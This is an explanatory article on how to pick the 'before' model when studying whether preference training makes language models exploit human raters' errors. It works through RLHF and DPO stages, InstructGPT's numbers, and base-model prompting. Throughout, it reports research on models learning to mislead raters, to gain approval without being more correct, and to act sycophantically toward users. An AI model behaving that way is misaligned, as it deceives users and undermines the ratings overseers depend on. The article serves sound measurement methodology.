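# Choosing the "before" model in before-and-after studies of preference training

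## The training stages and the human ratings that are compared

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which a developer adjusts a language model toward the answers preferred by judges, who are people or models standing in for them. Judges make mistakes, so an answer that only looks right can earn as much reward as one that is right. To find out whether training leads a model to exploit this known weakness, researchers run before-and-after studies. They put the same questions to a preference-trained model and a reference model, and compare how people rate the two sets of answers. The reference model may be an earlier checkpoint of the same model (a saved copy of its weights), a simpler or different model, or the same model with another way of picking its answers.

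### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

The sample answers below are made-up responses to the question "Which city lies farther north, Rome or New York?" The right answer is Rome, by about one degree of latitude, though many people guess New York because its winters are colder.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on the later stages of training, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006,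 the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Asked about Rome and New York, a base model may answer, or it may write another quiz question, because quiz questions often appear in lists.

Some developers add midtraining, a shorter run on selected material. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and the team deliberately included instructions with responses and worked reasoning. Such a base model has already been trained on text that resembles an assistant's responses, so it is more likely to give the Rome question a plain reply. Models called "base models" can therefore have rather different training histories.

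In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the network on example requests paired with good answers. The network is still trained to predict the next token, but all the text is now the kind the developer wants. SFT for the Olmo 3 Instruct models, which are meant for general chat, used about 2.15 million prompts. The SFT checkpoint answers the question, "Rome is farther north," and stops. If the common mistake was the stronger pattern in its training text, it replies "New York is farther north" in the same form.

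Preference training starts from there. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, outline it, the developer draws pairs of answers from the SFT checkpoint and asks people which of the two is better. Those choices train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

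P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters should choose it about 73 percent of the time. The developer fits the scores to the recorded choices, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose raters compare two answers to the question of whether Rome or New York is further north. One is "Rome" and the other is "Rome, at about 42 degrees north, sits slightly above New York, at about 41; New York's colder winters mislead many people." Most will reasonably pick the longer one. But the reward model now has evidence in favour of explanations, figures and a confident tone, as well as Rome. The wrong answer "New York, whose harsher winters reflect its higher latitude" also offers an explanation in a confident tone. If the reward model scores that answer well, reinforcement learning will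 make it more common, and a hurried rater may accept it too.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The preferences need not come from people. For much of the Olmo 3 Instruct preference data, the team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a very small one, assuming the large model's would be better. A GPT model judged other pairs. Pairs built from a large and a small model were biased toward longer answers, and the team limited the length difference to 100 tokens in its chat data because models otherwise learned to be wordy. Researchers can still test whether people accept such a model's errors more readily, but they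 can't conclude that the model learned this from human raters.

Many recipes end with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses the same learning loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For the Rome question, a program would compare the final answer with a stored "Rome" and give no reward for "New York", however persuasive the argument. This stage matters to before-and-after studies because released assistants have usually been through it. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 65.1 percent after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after the final reinforcement-learning stage. A study that compared only the first and last scores would attribute the whole 22-point gain to preference training, although about a third of it came after DPO. On AlpacaEval, an automated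 benchmark of chat quality, the same three checkpoints scored 21.8, 43.3 and 40.9, so the gain came with DPO and the score fell slightly in the final stage.

The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread*, a 2026 paper that follows several open models stage by stage, lists the checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 as base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. It also includes a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT. The model immediately before preference training is therefore not always an SFT checkpoint, and identifying it requires looking up the lineage, the chain of checkpoints each trained from the one before.

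### Blinded ratings against a gold label

In a before-and-after study both models answer the same questions, and human raters judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers hold a gold label for each question, a verdict reached by some more reliable route, such as several experts with no time limit or a full battery of tests for a computer program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used this design. Their raters had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program, and no rater saw a question twice, since practice might have sharpened the second verdict. (Their finding that raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF is in dispute: Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, blame much of it on truncated texts in the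 training set-up, though they did not repeat the human ratings.)

Such a study measures three quantities. Approval is the share of answers that raters accept as correct. Correctness is the share of answers that match the gold label. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. The counts below are invented and cover 200 questions, with an SFT checkpoint as the reference model.

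| | SFT checkpoint | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, accepted | 80 | 85 |
| Right answers, rejected | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong answers, accepted | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong answers, rejected | 60 | 35 |
| Approval | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Correctness | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| False-positive rate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

Approval rose by 15 points while correctness did not change. Researchers interpret this pattern as exploitation, a rise in approval that comes from raters' errors rather than better answers. The raters were asked only whether each answer was right. The preference-trained model was right no more often, so if they accepted many more of its answers, something other than correctness persuaded them.

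That inference also depends on the false-positive rate. Five of the 30 extra acceptances in the table were right answers that raters would earlier have rejected. This is a real improvement, perhaps because the explanations became clearer, and it accounts for 2.5 points of the 15-point rise in approval. The other 12.5 points come from wrong answers. If raters had instead accepted all 100 right answers and the same 40 wrong ones as before, approval would have risen by 10 points, to 70 percent, with correctness still unchanged, and raters would have been misled no more often. A win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to the other's, is even less informative because it involves no gold label.

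The false-positive rate can also be misleading. Suppose training had instead corrected 40 of the SFT checkpoint's 100 wrong answers, all of them obvious mistakes the raters had caught, and left the other 60 unchanged. Raters accepted 40 of those 60 before and would accept the same 40 now. But the rate, taken over each model's own errors, would rise from 40 percent to 67 percent, only because the obvious mistakes were gone. Wen and colleagues guard against this by counting only questions that both models got wrong. In this example, that gives the sensible result of 67 percent for both models, though it leaves a smaller sample.

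### What the "before" column contributes

The gap between the columns reflects every difference between the two models, so the table does not show that preference training caused it.

If the "before" model were an equally accurate base model whose wrong answers tended to break off or wander into the next quiz question, raters might accept only 15 of its 100 errors. The false-positive rate would then rise by 50 points instead of 25, and half of that rise would reflect a model learning to finish an answer in the expected form, which SFT teaches without any preference data. If the "before" model were instead a released chat assistant that its makers had already trained on preferences, raters might accept 60 of its errors, and the rise would shrink to five points. That would not mean preference training is harmless, because the "before" figure would already include much of its effect.

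Researchers have used, or could use, five kinds of reference model. A few-shot prompted base model has example exchanges in its prompt that get it to answer like an assistant without changing its weights. The SFT checkpoint is usually the model that preference training starts from. A general-purpose chat model is a released assistant that has already had supervised and preference training, to which researchers add another round of preference training. A model trained for one task has learned from examples to do only what the study tests, and preference training then continues on that task. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from one model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights.

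### The reference model and the reference policy

Papers on preference training also speak of a "reference policy", sometimes shortened to "reference model", and mean something else by it. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it learned from, so the usual training objective includes a penalty for drifting away from a fixed policy. Writing π for the model in training and ρ for the reference policy, training maximizes

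average reward − β × KL(π‖ρ)

where KL(π‖ρ), the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over answers y drawn from the model in training. If every answer that the model gives is ten times as likely under π as under ρ, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the Rome example, suppose the reference policy gives the plain right answer five times as often as the persuasive wrong one, and the reward model mistakenly scores the wrong one two points higher. With β at 4, the right answer is still about three times as likely as the wrong one, but with β at 1 the wrong one becomes more likely. DPO rearranges the formula to express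 the reward as β × log(π(y)/ρ(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given question. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so DPO needs a reference policy but no reward model.

In the standard recipe, the SFT checkpoint is both the starting point of training and the reference policy, and studies often use it as the reference model too. But a study can instead compare the trained model with a prompted base model, even though the penalty tied training to the SFT checkpoint. The reference policy and reference model can also differ when a developer applies DPO to a public preference dataset without access to the model that wrote the answers. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a stand-in on only the preferred answers and use it as the reference policy. This stand-in would be a doubtful reference model for a study of exploitation, since it has already learned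 from what the raters liked.

Some recent training has no reference policy. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of the same course that many reasoning recipes dropped the KL penalty, as did two 2026 Chinese model families built for tool use, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. When his group trained an agent to work at a command line, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. A study of a model trained this way still needs a reference model, but the training objective doesn't indicate which one to use. When there is a penalty, the KL figure from the training run measures the distance to the reference policy. It describes the gap between a study's two models only if the reference policy and the reference model are the same checkpoint.

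## What the difference between two models measures

A before-and-after study subtracts one number from another. Let m be the quantity that the study measures, such as the false-positive rate. Its values for the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained model are m(B), m(S) and m(R). The change from the base model to the preference-trained model splits exactly into two parts:

m(R) − m(B) = [m(S) − m(B)] + [m(R) − m(S)]

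or, for short, R−B = (S−B) + (R−S). In the last section's invented example the three rates were 15, 40 and 65 percent, so the total rise of 50 points is 25 plus 25. Only R−S concerns preference training, while S−B belongs to SFT.

The two parts can be very unequal. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) includes a test of how well OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, recalls information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 times in 400, the SFT checkpoint 58 times and the DPO checkpoint 49 times. The number of failures therefore fell by 136 during SFT and by nine during preference training.

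A researcher also cannot estimate the split between SFT and DPO on one model and apply it to another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports how widely OLMo 2 models spread their probability over possible continuations of a story. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the spread by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

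### When R−S is the effect of preference training

The subtraction is valid arithmetic for any two models. It gives the effect of preference training only if nothing else differs, which comes to five conditions:

- Preference training started from S itself, not from a similar checkpoint.
- Both models answered the same prompts.
- Both models used the same sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.
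- The same pool of raters judged both sets of answers under the same instructions.
- The developer trained nothing else between S and R.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) come close to meeting these conditions in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They ran reinforcement learning on their own SFT models, then gave the SFT and RLHF models the same held-out prompts and sampled from both with identical settings. On English prompts that tested for harmful answers, raters preferred the RLHF model 62 percent of the time and the SFT model 5 percent, with the rest tied. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 percent. These figures estimate R−S in raters' preferences, not in correctness.

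A shared parent also allows a fair comparison of two training methods. In one experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, an SFT checkpoint had a spread of 2.35. DPO reduced it to 2.17, and PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF) reduced it to 2.19. Both methods started from the same checkpoint, so the 0.02 difference in their results is a difference between the methods.

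Using a released assistant as R usually breaks the last condition, because RLVR often follows preference training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures how strongly a cue in the prompt that points to one answer pulls a model toward that answer. It tests five open models, each at its DPO checkpoint and after the final reinforcement-learning stage. Susceptibility to the cue rose during that final stage in 19 of 20 combinations of model and cue type.

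In the same work, Meta's instruct model was less susceptible than Tulu 3, which was trained with an open recipe, by 0.15 to 0.16, although both start from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model. R−B, the difference between a finished assistant and its base model, depends on the whole recipe, so it is a poor measure of any one stage.

### Why the split depends on the order of the stages

Suppose that a base model answers 40 of 100 requests usably. SFT or preference training alone would raise this to 80, and both together, in either order, would raise it to 90. With SFT first, S−B is 40 points and R−S is 10. If the developer could run preference training first, preference training would add 40 points and SFT would add 10. Neither split is wrong. The two stages teach some of the same things, and the gain from what they share is counted toward whichever stage comes first.

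*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) followed a set of instruction-following failures through later checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think to see which parts of the input drove the model's choice of words. SFT shifted these patterns most and RLVR much less. One explanation the paper offers is that SFT may have already corrected many of the failures, leaving little for RLVR to change, though SFT is also aimed more directly at following instructions.

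A stage's effect can change sign as well as size depending on the starting model. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Distillation isn't preference training, but developers also add it as a stage in a sequence. With small Qwen2.5 models as students, distillation added about 19 points of accuracy to base models and about 2.5 to instruct models. In another experiment, a Qwen3 base model gained 10.3 points from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Distillation from the same teacher lowered the accuracy of a copy that had first been through RLVR from 38.5 percent to 28.4.

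Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested the order directly. They trained three base models on survey answers typical of two demographic groups, mixed in set proportions, and measured how far each model exaggerated the majority in its training data. All the models began with SFT, followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer against others from the same model) or both, in either order. Models trained with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated the majority least, while those trained in the reverse order exaggerated it strongly. The researchers suggest that DPO leaves a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all alike, which gives GRPO little to compare. DPO doesn't need varied samples because it learns from fixed pairs.

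Liu and colleagues also started DPO from SFT checkpoints that were already biased toward one group. DPO on evenly balanced data barely changed this bias, whereas a second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed it. A preference-trained model can therefore show a strong bias that preference training neither created nor removed. Seeing this requires comparing the preference-trained model (R) with the SFT checkpoint (S) rather than the base model (B).

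Preference training on human ratings may not work before SFT. When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO on a model that had not been through SFT, its command of language deteriorated badly. Their R−S is therefore the effect of preference training on a model that has had a particular course of SFT. Researchers can vary that starting point by beginning preference training from different checkpoints.

### InstructGPT and its three "before" models

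InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how much the choice of "before" model matters, because its developers compared it with several reference models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 base models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts and the reward model's data 33,000. The researchers then used PPO to train the models on 31,000 more prompts, with a KL penalty and, in the main version, some ordinary pretraining text mixed in to preserve general skills.

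The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3 percent of the time. When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix before each request, they preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4 percent of the time.

How much of InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 could a prompt have supplied? Subtracting 71 from 85 doesn't answer this. Approval and correctness each belong to one model, so they can be subtracted, but a win rate belongs to a pair. The Bradley-Terry model, which the last section used to score answers, gives a way round this if each model gets a score of its own. For a win rate w it implies

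score of the winner − score of the loser = ln(w / (1 − w))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of winning. It is zero at a win rate of 50 percent, and gaps on this scale can be added together.

The log-odds of InstructGPT winning are ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 against plain GPT-3 and ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90 against prompted GPT-3. The difference, 0.84 before rounding, is the estimated gap between prompted and plain GPT-3. This is 48 percent of InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3, so under this model adding a prefix, with no training, closes nearly half the gap. A difference of 0.84 means that prompted GPT-3 would beat plain GPT-3 about 70 percent of the time, with a 95 percent range of roughly 63 to 76 percent if the errors in the two win rates are independent.

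Ouyang and colleagues also report a win rate of 73.4 ± 2 percent for InstructGPT against "our baseline", the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose that model as a common opponent because it ranked near the middle of their models. The prompts again came from held-out customers. The win rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.02.

| Reference model | InstructGPT's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
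| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% | 0.90 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 1.02 |

By this calculation, R−S is about 59 percent of R−B, and SFT accounts for the remaining 0.72. A study that used plain GPT-3 as its only reference model would overstate the effect of preference training by about 70 percent.

Even the SFT figure doesn't meet the conditions for R−S, because PPO didn't start from the SFT model used in the comparison. That model had trained for 16 epochs (passes through the data), while PPO started from one trained for two epochs with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. The developers tried several starting models and found that the choice seemed to have little effect on raters' scores, so the mismatch probably didn't change the win rate much.

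Preference data also influenced the reference models. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good few-shot prefix, and the team kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. The team also used the reward model to choose the SFT checkpoint. Neither choice involved training the weights on preferences, but both moved the reference models a little toward what raters liked, which would make the measured effect of preference training smaller.

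### Why the win rates do not fit one scale

In the table, InstructGPT beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this means prompted GPT-3 is slightly better than the SFT model and would win 53 percent of their contests. Ouyang and colleagues rank the SFT model above prompted GPT-3 in their overall results, but the margins of error are wide enough to account for the difference.

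The InstructGPT researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with written instructions. Against the SFT baseline, the FLAN model won 29.8 percent of comparisons and the T0 model won 26.8 percent. Adding InstructGPT's gap over the baseline to the baseline's gap over each model predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87 percent of the time and the T0 model 88 percent. When raters compared the models directly, InstructGPT won 78 ± 4 and 79 ± 4 percent. Both predictions were 9 points too high, which is more than the error margins can explain.

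One possible reason is that models differ more on some prompts than on others. Suppose models X, Y and Z are equally good on half of the prompts, while on the other half X leads Y by 3 points on the log-odds scale and Y leads Z by 3. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each half. X beats Y in 50 percent of contests on the first half and 95 percent on the second, or 73 percent overall, and Y beats Z equally often. Adding the log-odds of the two overall win rates predicts that X beats Z 88 percent of the time. The true figure is 75 percent, because X wins only half the contests on the prompts where all three are equal, so the Bradley-Terry model fails on the full set of prompts.

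People's judgments can also fail to fit the model in other ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Groups of raters may also want different things, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover what each group wants. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when preferences depend on something the fitted model doesn't observe and pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank the options by their average chance of winning. This ranking need not match the options' average value to the people choosing. An average chance of winning also depends on the opponents, so adding or removing a model from the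 comparison can change the order of the others.

Researchers who only need to rank models can accept this. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers, uses Bradley-Terry scores but notes that they assume a particular form for the win rates. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses plain win rates instead, because Bradley-Terry scores require comparisons to be transitive and those between language models often aren't. A plain win rate is safe to report, but it describes only one pair of models and can't be split into stages.

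The figure of 70 percent for prompted against plain GPT-3 is therefore an estimate that assumes the gaps between models add up. In the FLAN and T0 cases, the added-up gap was larger than the measured one. If the same were true of the prompt, the gap between prompted and plain GPT-3 would be more than 0.84, and the prompt would account for more of InstructGPT's lead. Comparing the two directly would settle this. To divide a preference gain into stages, researchers should collect ratings that compare each neighbouring pair of models and the first model with the last, then check whether the gaps add up.

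### A result that changes sign with the reference model

Rates measured for a single model avoid the scaling problem, and for InstructGPT the change in one of them reverses direction depending on the "before" model. Raters checked whether answers to closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, contained information that was not in the source. Ouyang and colleagues report rates of 41 percent for GPT-3 and 21 percent for InstructGPT in their text, and the chart beside it has bars for the other models but no printed values. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, also gives the SFT rate. The post's results, combined across the three model sizes, appear below with the differences between stages.

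| Measure | GPT-3 (B) | SFT (S) | InstructGPT (R) | S−B | R−S | R−B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts (%) | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 | −33.6 | +9.4 | −24.2 |
| Truthful and informative answers, TruthfulQA (%) | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 | −1.8 | +20.7 | +18.9 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (%) | 81.1 | 88.0 | 90.2 | +6.9 | +2.2 | +9.1 |
| Toxicity score (× 100) | 23.3 | 19.9 | 19.6 | −3.4 | −0.3 | −3.7 |

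In the post's figures, InstructGPT's rate of invented facts was less than half of GPT-3's but more than double the SFT model's. SFT lowered the rate by 33.6 points, from 41.4 percent to 7.8, and the later training raised it by 9.4 points, to 17.2. The paper gives 21 percent for InstructGPT, and neither document explains the difference, but the higher figure would make the rise over SFT larger.

The rise doesn't prove that preference training taught the model to invent things, because the SFT model may have written shorter summaries, which leave less room for invented details. The contractors' example answers averaged 38 tokens, and on a separate toxicity test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected the SFT model of giving very short or degenerate responses. PPO also started from a different checkpoint than the SFT model in the comparison, which may have contributed. A cleaner test would match the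 two models' answers for length and start PPO from that SFT model.

On the other measures, the choice of "before" model doesn't change the direction of the difference, but the stage that produced most of the change varies. Almost all of the fall in toxicity came with SFT, while all of the gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, came after it.

TruthfulQA results also depend on what else a developer trains on alongside preferences. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 gave truthful answers 43.8 percent of the time and the SFT model 85.2 percent. PPO on the reward model alone reached 94.4 percent, but the main InstructGPT version, which mixed in pretraining text, reached only 61.0 percent. With the same reference model and questions, R−S is therefore +9.2 points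 for PPO alone and −24.2 for the main version. Much of the SFT model's score came from declining to answer, since only 20.6 percent of its answers were both truthful and informative. Both PPO versions scored higher on that stricter measure, with 58.8 percent for PPO alone and 31.5 percent with pretraining text.

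## A prompted base model as the starting point

A base model is the earliest "before" model that a study can use. In principle, its developer has trained it on neither example answers nor preferences, so a comparison with it should capture everything that later training added. But a base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so researchers need a way to get answers from it. Their method affects how helpful the model looks and how much of any later change they credit to training.

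### What a base model does with a question

A base model given the Rome question may continue the text instead of answering. If it does answer, it may then write more questions and answers until it reaches a length limit. Instructions about format often have little effect, because ordinary text contains many requests that nobody carries out.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave models questions with no framing except, in some cases, a short request at the end. The base version of OLMo 2 13B cited a source in 5.3 percent of its answers, compared with 76.3 percent for the finished assistant built from it. The base models often just repeated the prompt.

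Some base models also fail at much simpler formats. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The base version of Mistral 7B gave no letter in up to a tenth of cases. The base version of OLMo 2 7B reliably gave a letter for a single question but not in the second turn of a conversation.

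### Ways of getting an answer

The most common way to get a base model to answer questions is a few-shot prompt. If the prompt contains three geography questions with short, correct answers, the model will most likely answer the next question briefly too, and a program cuts off whatever it writes after that. This can make a base model look far more helpful. For GPT-3, a prefix closed nearly half of the gap to InstructGPT. But if the example answers are long, polite and agreeable, the base model's answers will tend to be too. If a researcher copies the examples from an existing assistant, the "before" model's answers will also reflect some of what preference training taught that assistant.

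A simpler option is to use only labels, such as "Question:" and "Answer:" or "User:" and "Assistant:", with no examples. The choice of labels can also affect the model's behavior. When Yao and colleagues tested how far OLMo 2's base model followed other people's claims, it gave more weight to the user's opinion than to a professor's. With "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, it gave more weight to the professor's.

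Researchers can also use the finished assistant's chat template, the special markers that separate speakers' turns. This gives both models the same prompt, but a base model may never have seen the markers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the template raised Mistral's share of unreadable replies from 4.9 to 9.9 percent. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the share from 3.3 percent to zero.

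The choice of frame can change the sign of a result. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed models a conversation in which the assistant had already given a verdict on a factual claim. They measured how much more likely a model was to drop that verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user made a neutral remark. The figures below give this increase in probability for two sizes of Olmo 3.

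| Model | Plain speaker labels | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Change | +0.11 | +0.23 |
| 32B base | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 32B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Change | −0.06 | +0.04 |

Switching between plain labels and the chat template barely changed either Instruct model's score, but it changed both base models' scores by 0.10 or more. The plain-label results suggest that training made the 32-billion-parameter model slightly less likely to yield, while the chat-template results suggest that training made it slightly more likely. In other lineages, the format also affected the finished model. Tulu 3 8B, for example, scored 0.12 with plain labels and 0.23 with the chat template.

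The last method uses next-token probabilities instead of written answers. The researcher lists lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. This always yields an answer, even when the model was unlikely to give one. If a base model puts 2 percent on "A", 1 percent on "B" and 97 percent on other tokens, rescaling turns this into a 67 percent preference for A.

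Yao and colleagues checked for this problem by letting each model continue writing after they had read the letter probabilities. The letter it wrote matched the top-ranked one in at least 98.5 percent of cases, except for the Mistral base model and, on one dataset, the Qwen base model. The method can measure what a model knows and how easily a suggestion changes its answer, but not whether the model persuades people, because a single letter contains no explanation that could persuade a rater.

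### What happens to the answers that fail

Even with a good prompt, some of a base model's output will be unusable, and researchers have to decide how to count it. In an invented example, a base model and a second model are each given 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Both are right on 80 percent of the easy questions and 20 percent of the hard ones. Raters accept 20 percent of wrong answers to easy questions and 60 percent of wrong answers to hard ones. The models differ only in that the base model gives a usable answer to just 90 of the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones.

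| | Base model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 120 | 200 |
| Correctness | 78 of 120 (65%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| False-positive rate | 18 of 42 (43%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

Dropping the unusable answers makes it seem that training lowered correctness by 15 points and raised the false-positive rate by 9. Raters and models behaved the same way throughout, but the base model's remaining questions were mostly easy. Counting the 80 unusable answers as wrong lowers the base model's correctness to 39 percent, so training seems to have raised correctness by 11 points. If the researcher keeps only the 120 questions that both models answered, the models come out equal on both measures. That result is correct here, but it describes a set of questions that is three-quarters easy.

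Studies handle unusable answers in different ways. Naboulsi counted an answer with no citations as free of fabricated ones, which keeps every question in the sample but favours models that seldom cite. Huang and Cai dropped replies with no readable verdict and, when comparing written replies with probabilities, required at least 60 percent of replies to be readable. They also flagged any checkpoint that failed to distinguish plainly wrong actions from acceptable ones in a set of test stories. Yao and colleagues left OLMo 2's base model out of their conversation test, so its results cover three base models instead of four. A study should report the share of unusable answers for each model, because readers can't otherwise tell how much the sample has changed.

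### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

Sycophancy is the tendency to change an answer to suit what the user says. It is an obvious behavior for a model to exploit during preference training, since people often like to be agreed with. But if base models are already sycophantic, preference training can't be the only source.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) tested whether models built at Anthropic tend to agree with a user's stated opinion. The user gave an opinion and then asked a question with two possible answers, such as whether most recent research on text generation was on the wrong track. Large pretrained models already tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

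The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) then ran the test on OpenAI's models and reported the opposite in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*. A model that ignores the user's opinion should agree with it about half the time, and the base model davinci agreed 53.7 percent of the time. A reader suggested ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is", in case the assistant's reply needed a clearer opening. That raised davinci's rate to 56.7 percent and lowered that of davinci-002, another base model, from 53.5 to 52.6 percent.

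Some of OpenAI's later models did agree with users. In an earlier run on questions about language research, nostalgebraist had measured 49 percent agreement for davinci, 53 percent for a version with supervised fine-tuning and 93 percent for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO. These models don't form a single lineage, so the differences between them can't be attributed solely to the training stages.

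One possible explanation was that Anthropic's "zero steps of RLHF" model wasn't a true base model. Anthropic had previously fine-tuned models to behave as though 14 example conversations with a polite assistant came before every prompt. Ethan Perez replied that the 2022 paper did not use this step. If he is right, the two companies' base models did differ. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more, and instruction tuning increased it.

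Reports from 2026 also conflict. Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when a user merely challenged them. Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models "barely cave" and that alignment training introduces the tendency. Blank and colleagues traced most of the growth in sycophancy to preference training, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an internal direction linked to sycophancy very early in Olmo 3's pretraining.

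### Separating influence from firmness

Yao and colleagues argue that much of this conflict comes from the usual measure, the share of answers that change. An answer changes only if the user's influence outweighs the model's initial preference, so the same rate can come from a model that is hard to influence or from one that strongly preferred its first answer.

They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Tulu 3 starts from Llama's base model, so there are four base models and nine later checkpoints. Each question appeared once on its own and then with one added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B." Across 40 such sentences, the researchers varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke. They read the letter probabilities each time and calculated

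gap = ln p(model's own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, so the push must be at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives Rome a probability of 0.60 and New York 0.30, a gap in log probability of ln 2, or 0.69. The user says the answer is New York, which lowers the gap by 1.5 to −0.81, so New York becomes more likely. A preference-trained model gives Rome 0.95 and New York 0.01, a gap of 4.55. Even if the user's claim lowers this gap by 2.5, it is still 2.05, and Rome is nearly eight times as likely as New York. A study that counted only changed answers would rate the preference-trained model as less sycophantic, even though the user's claim shifted its log probabilities further.

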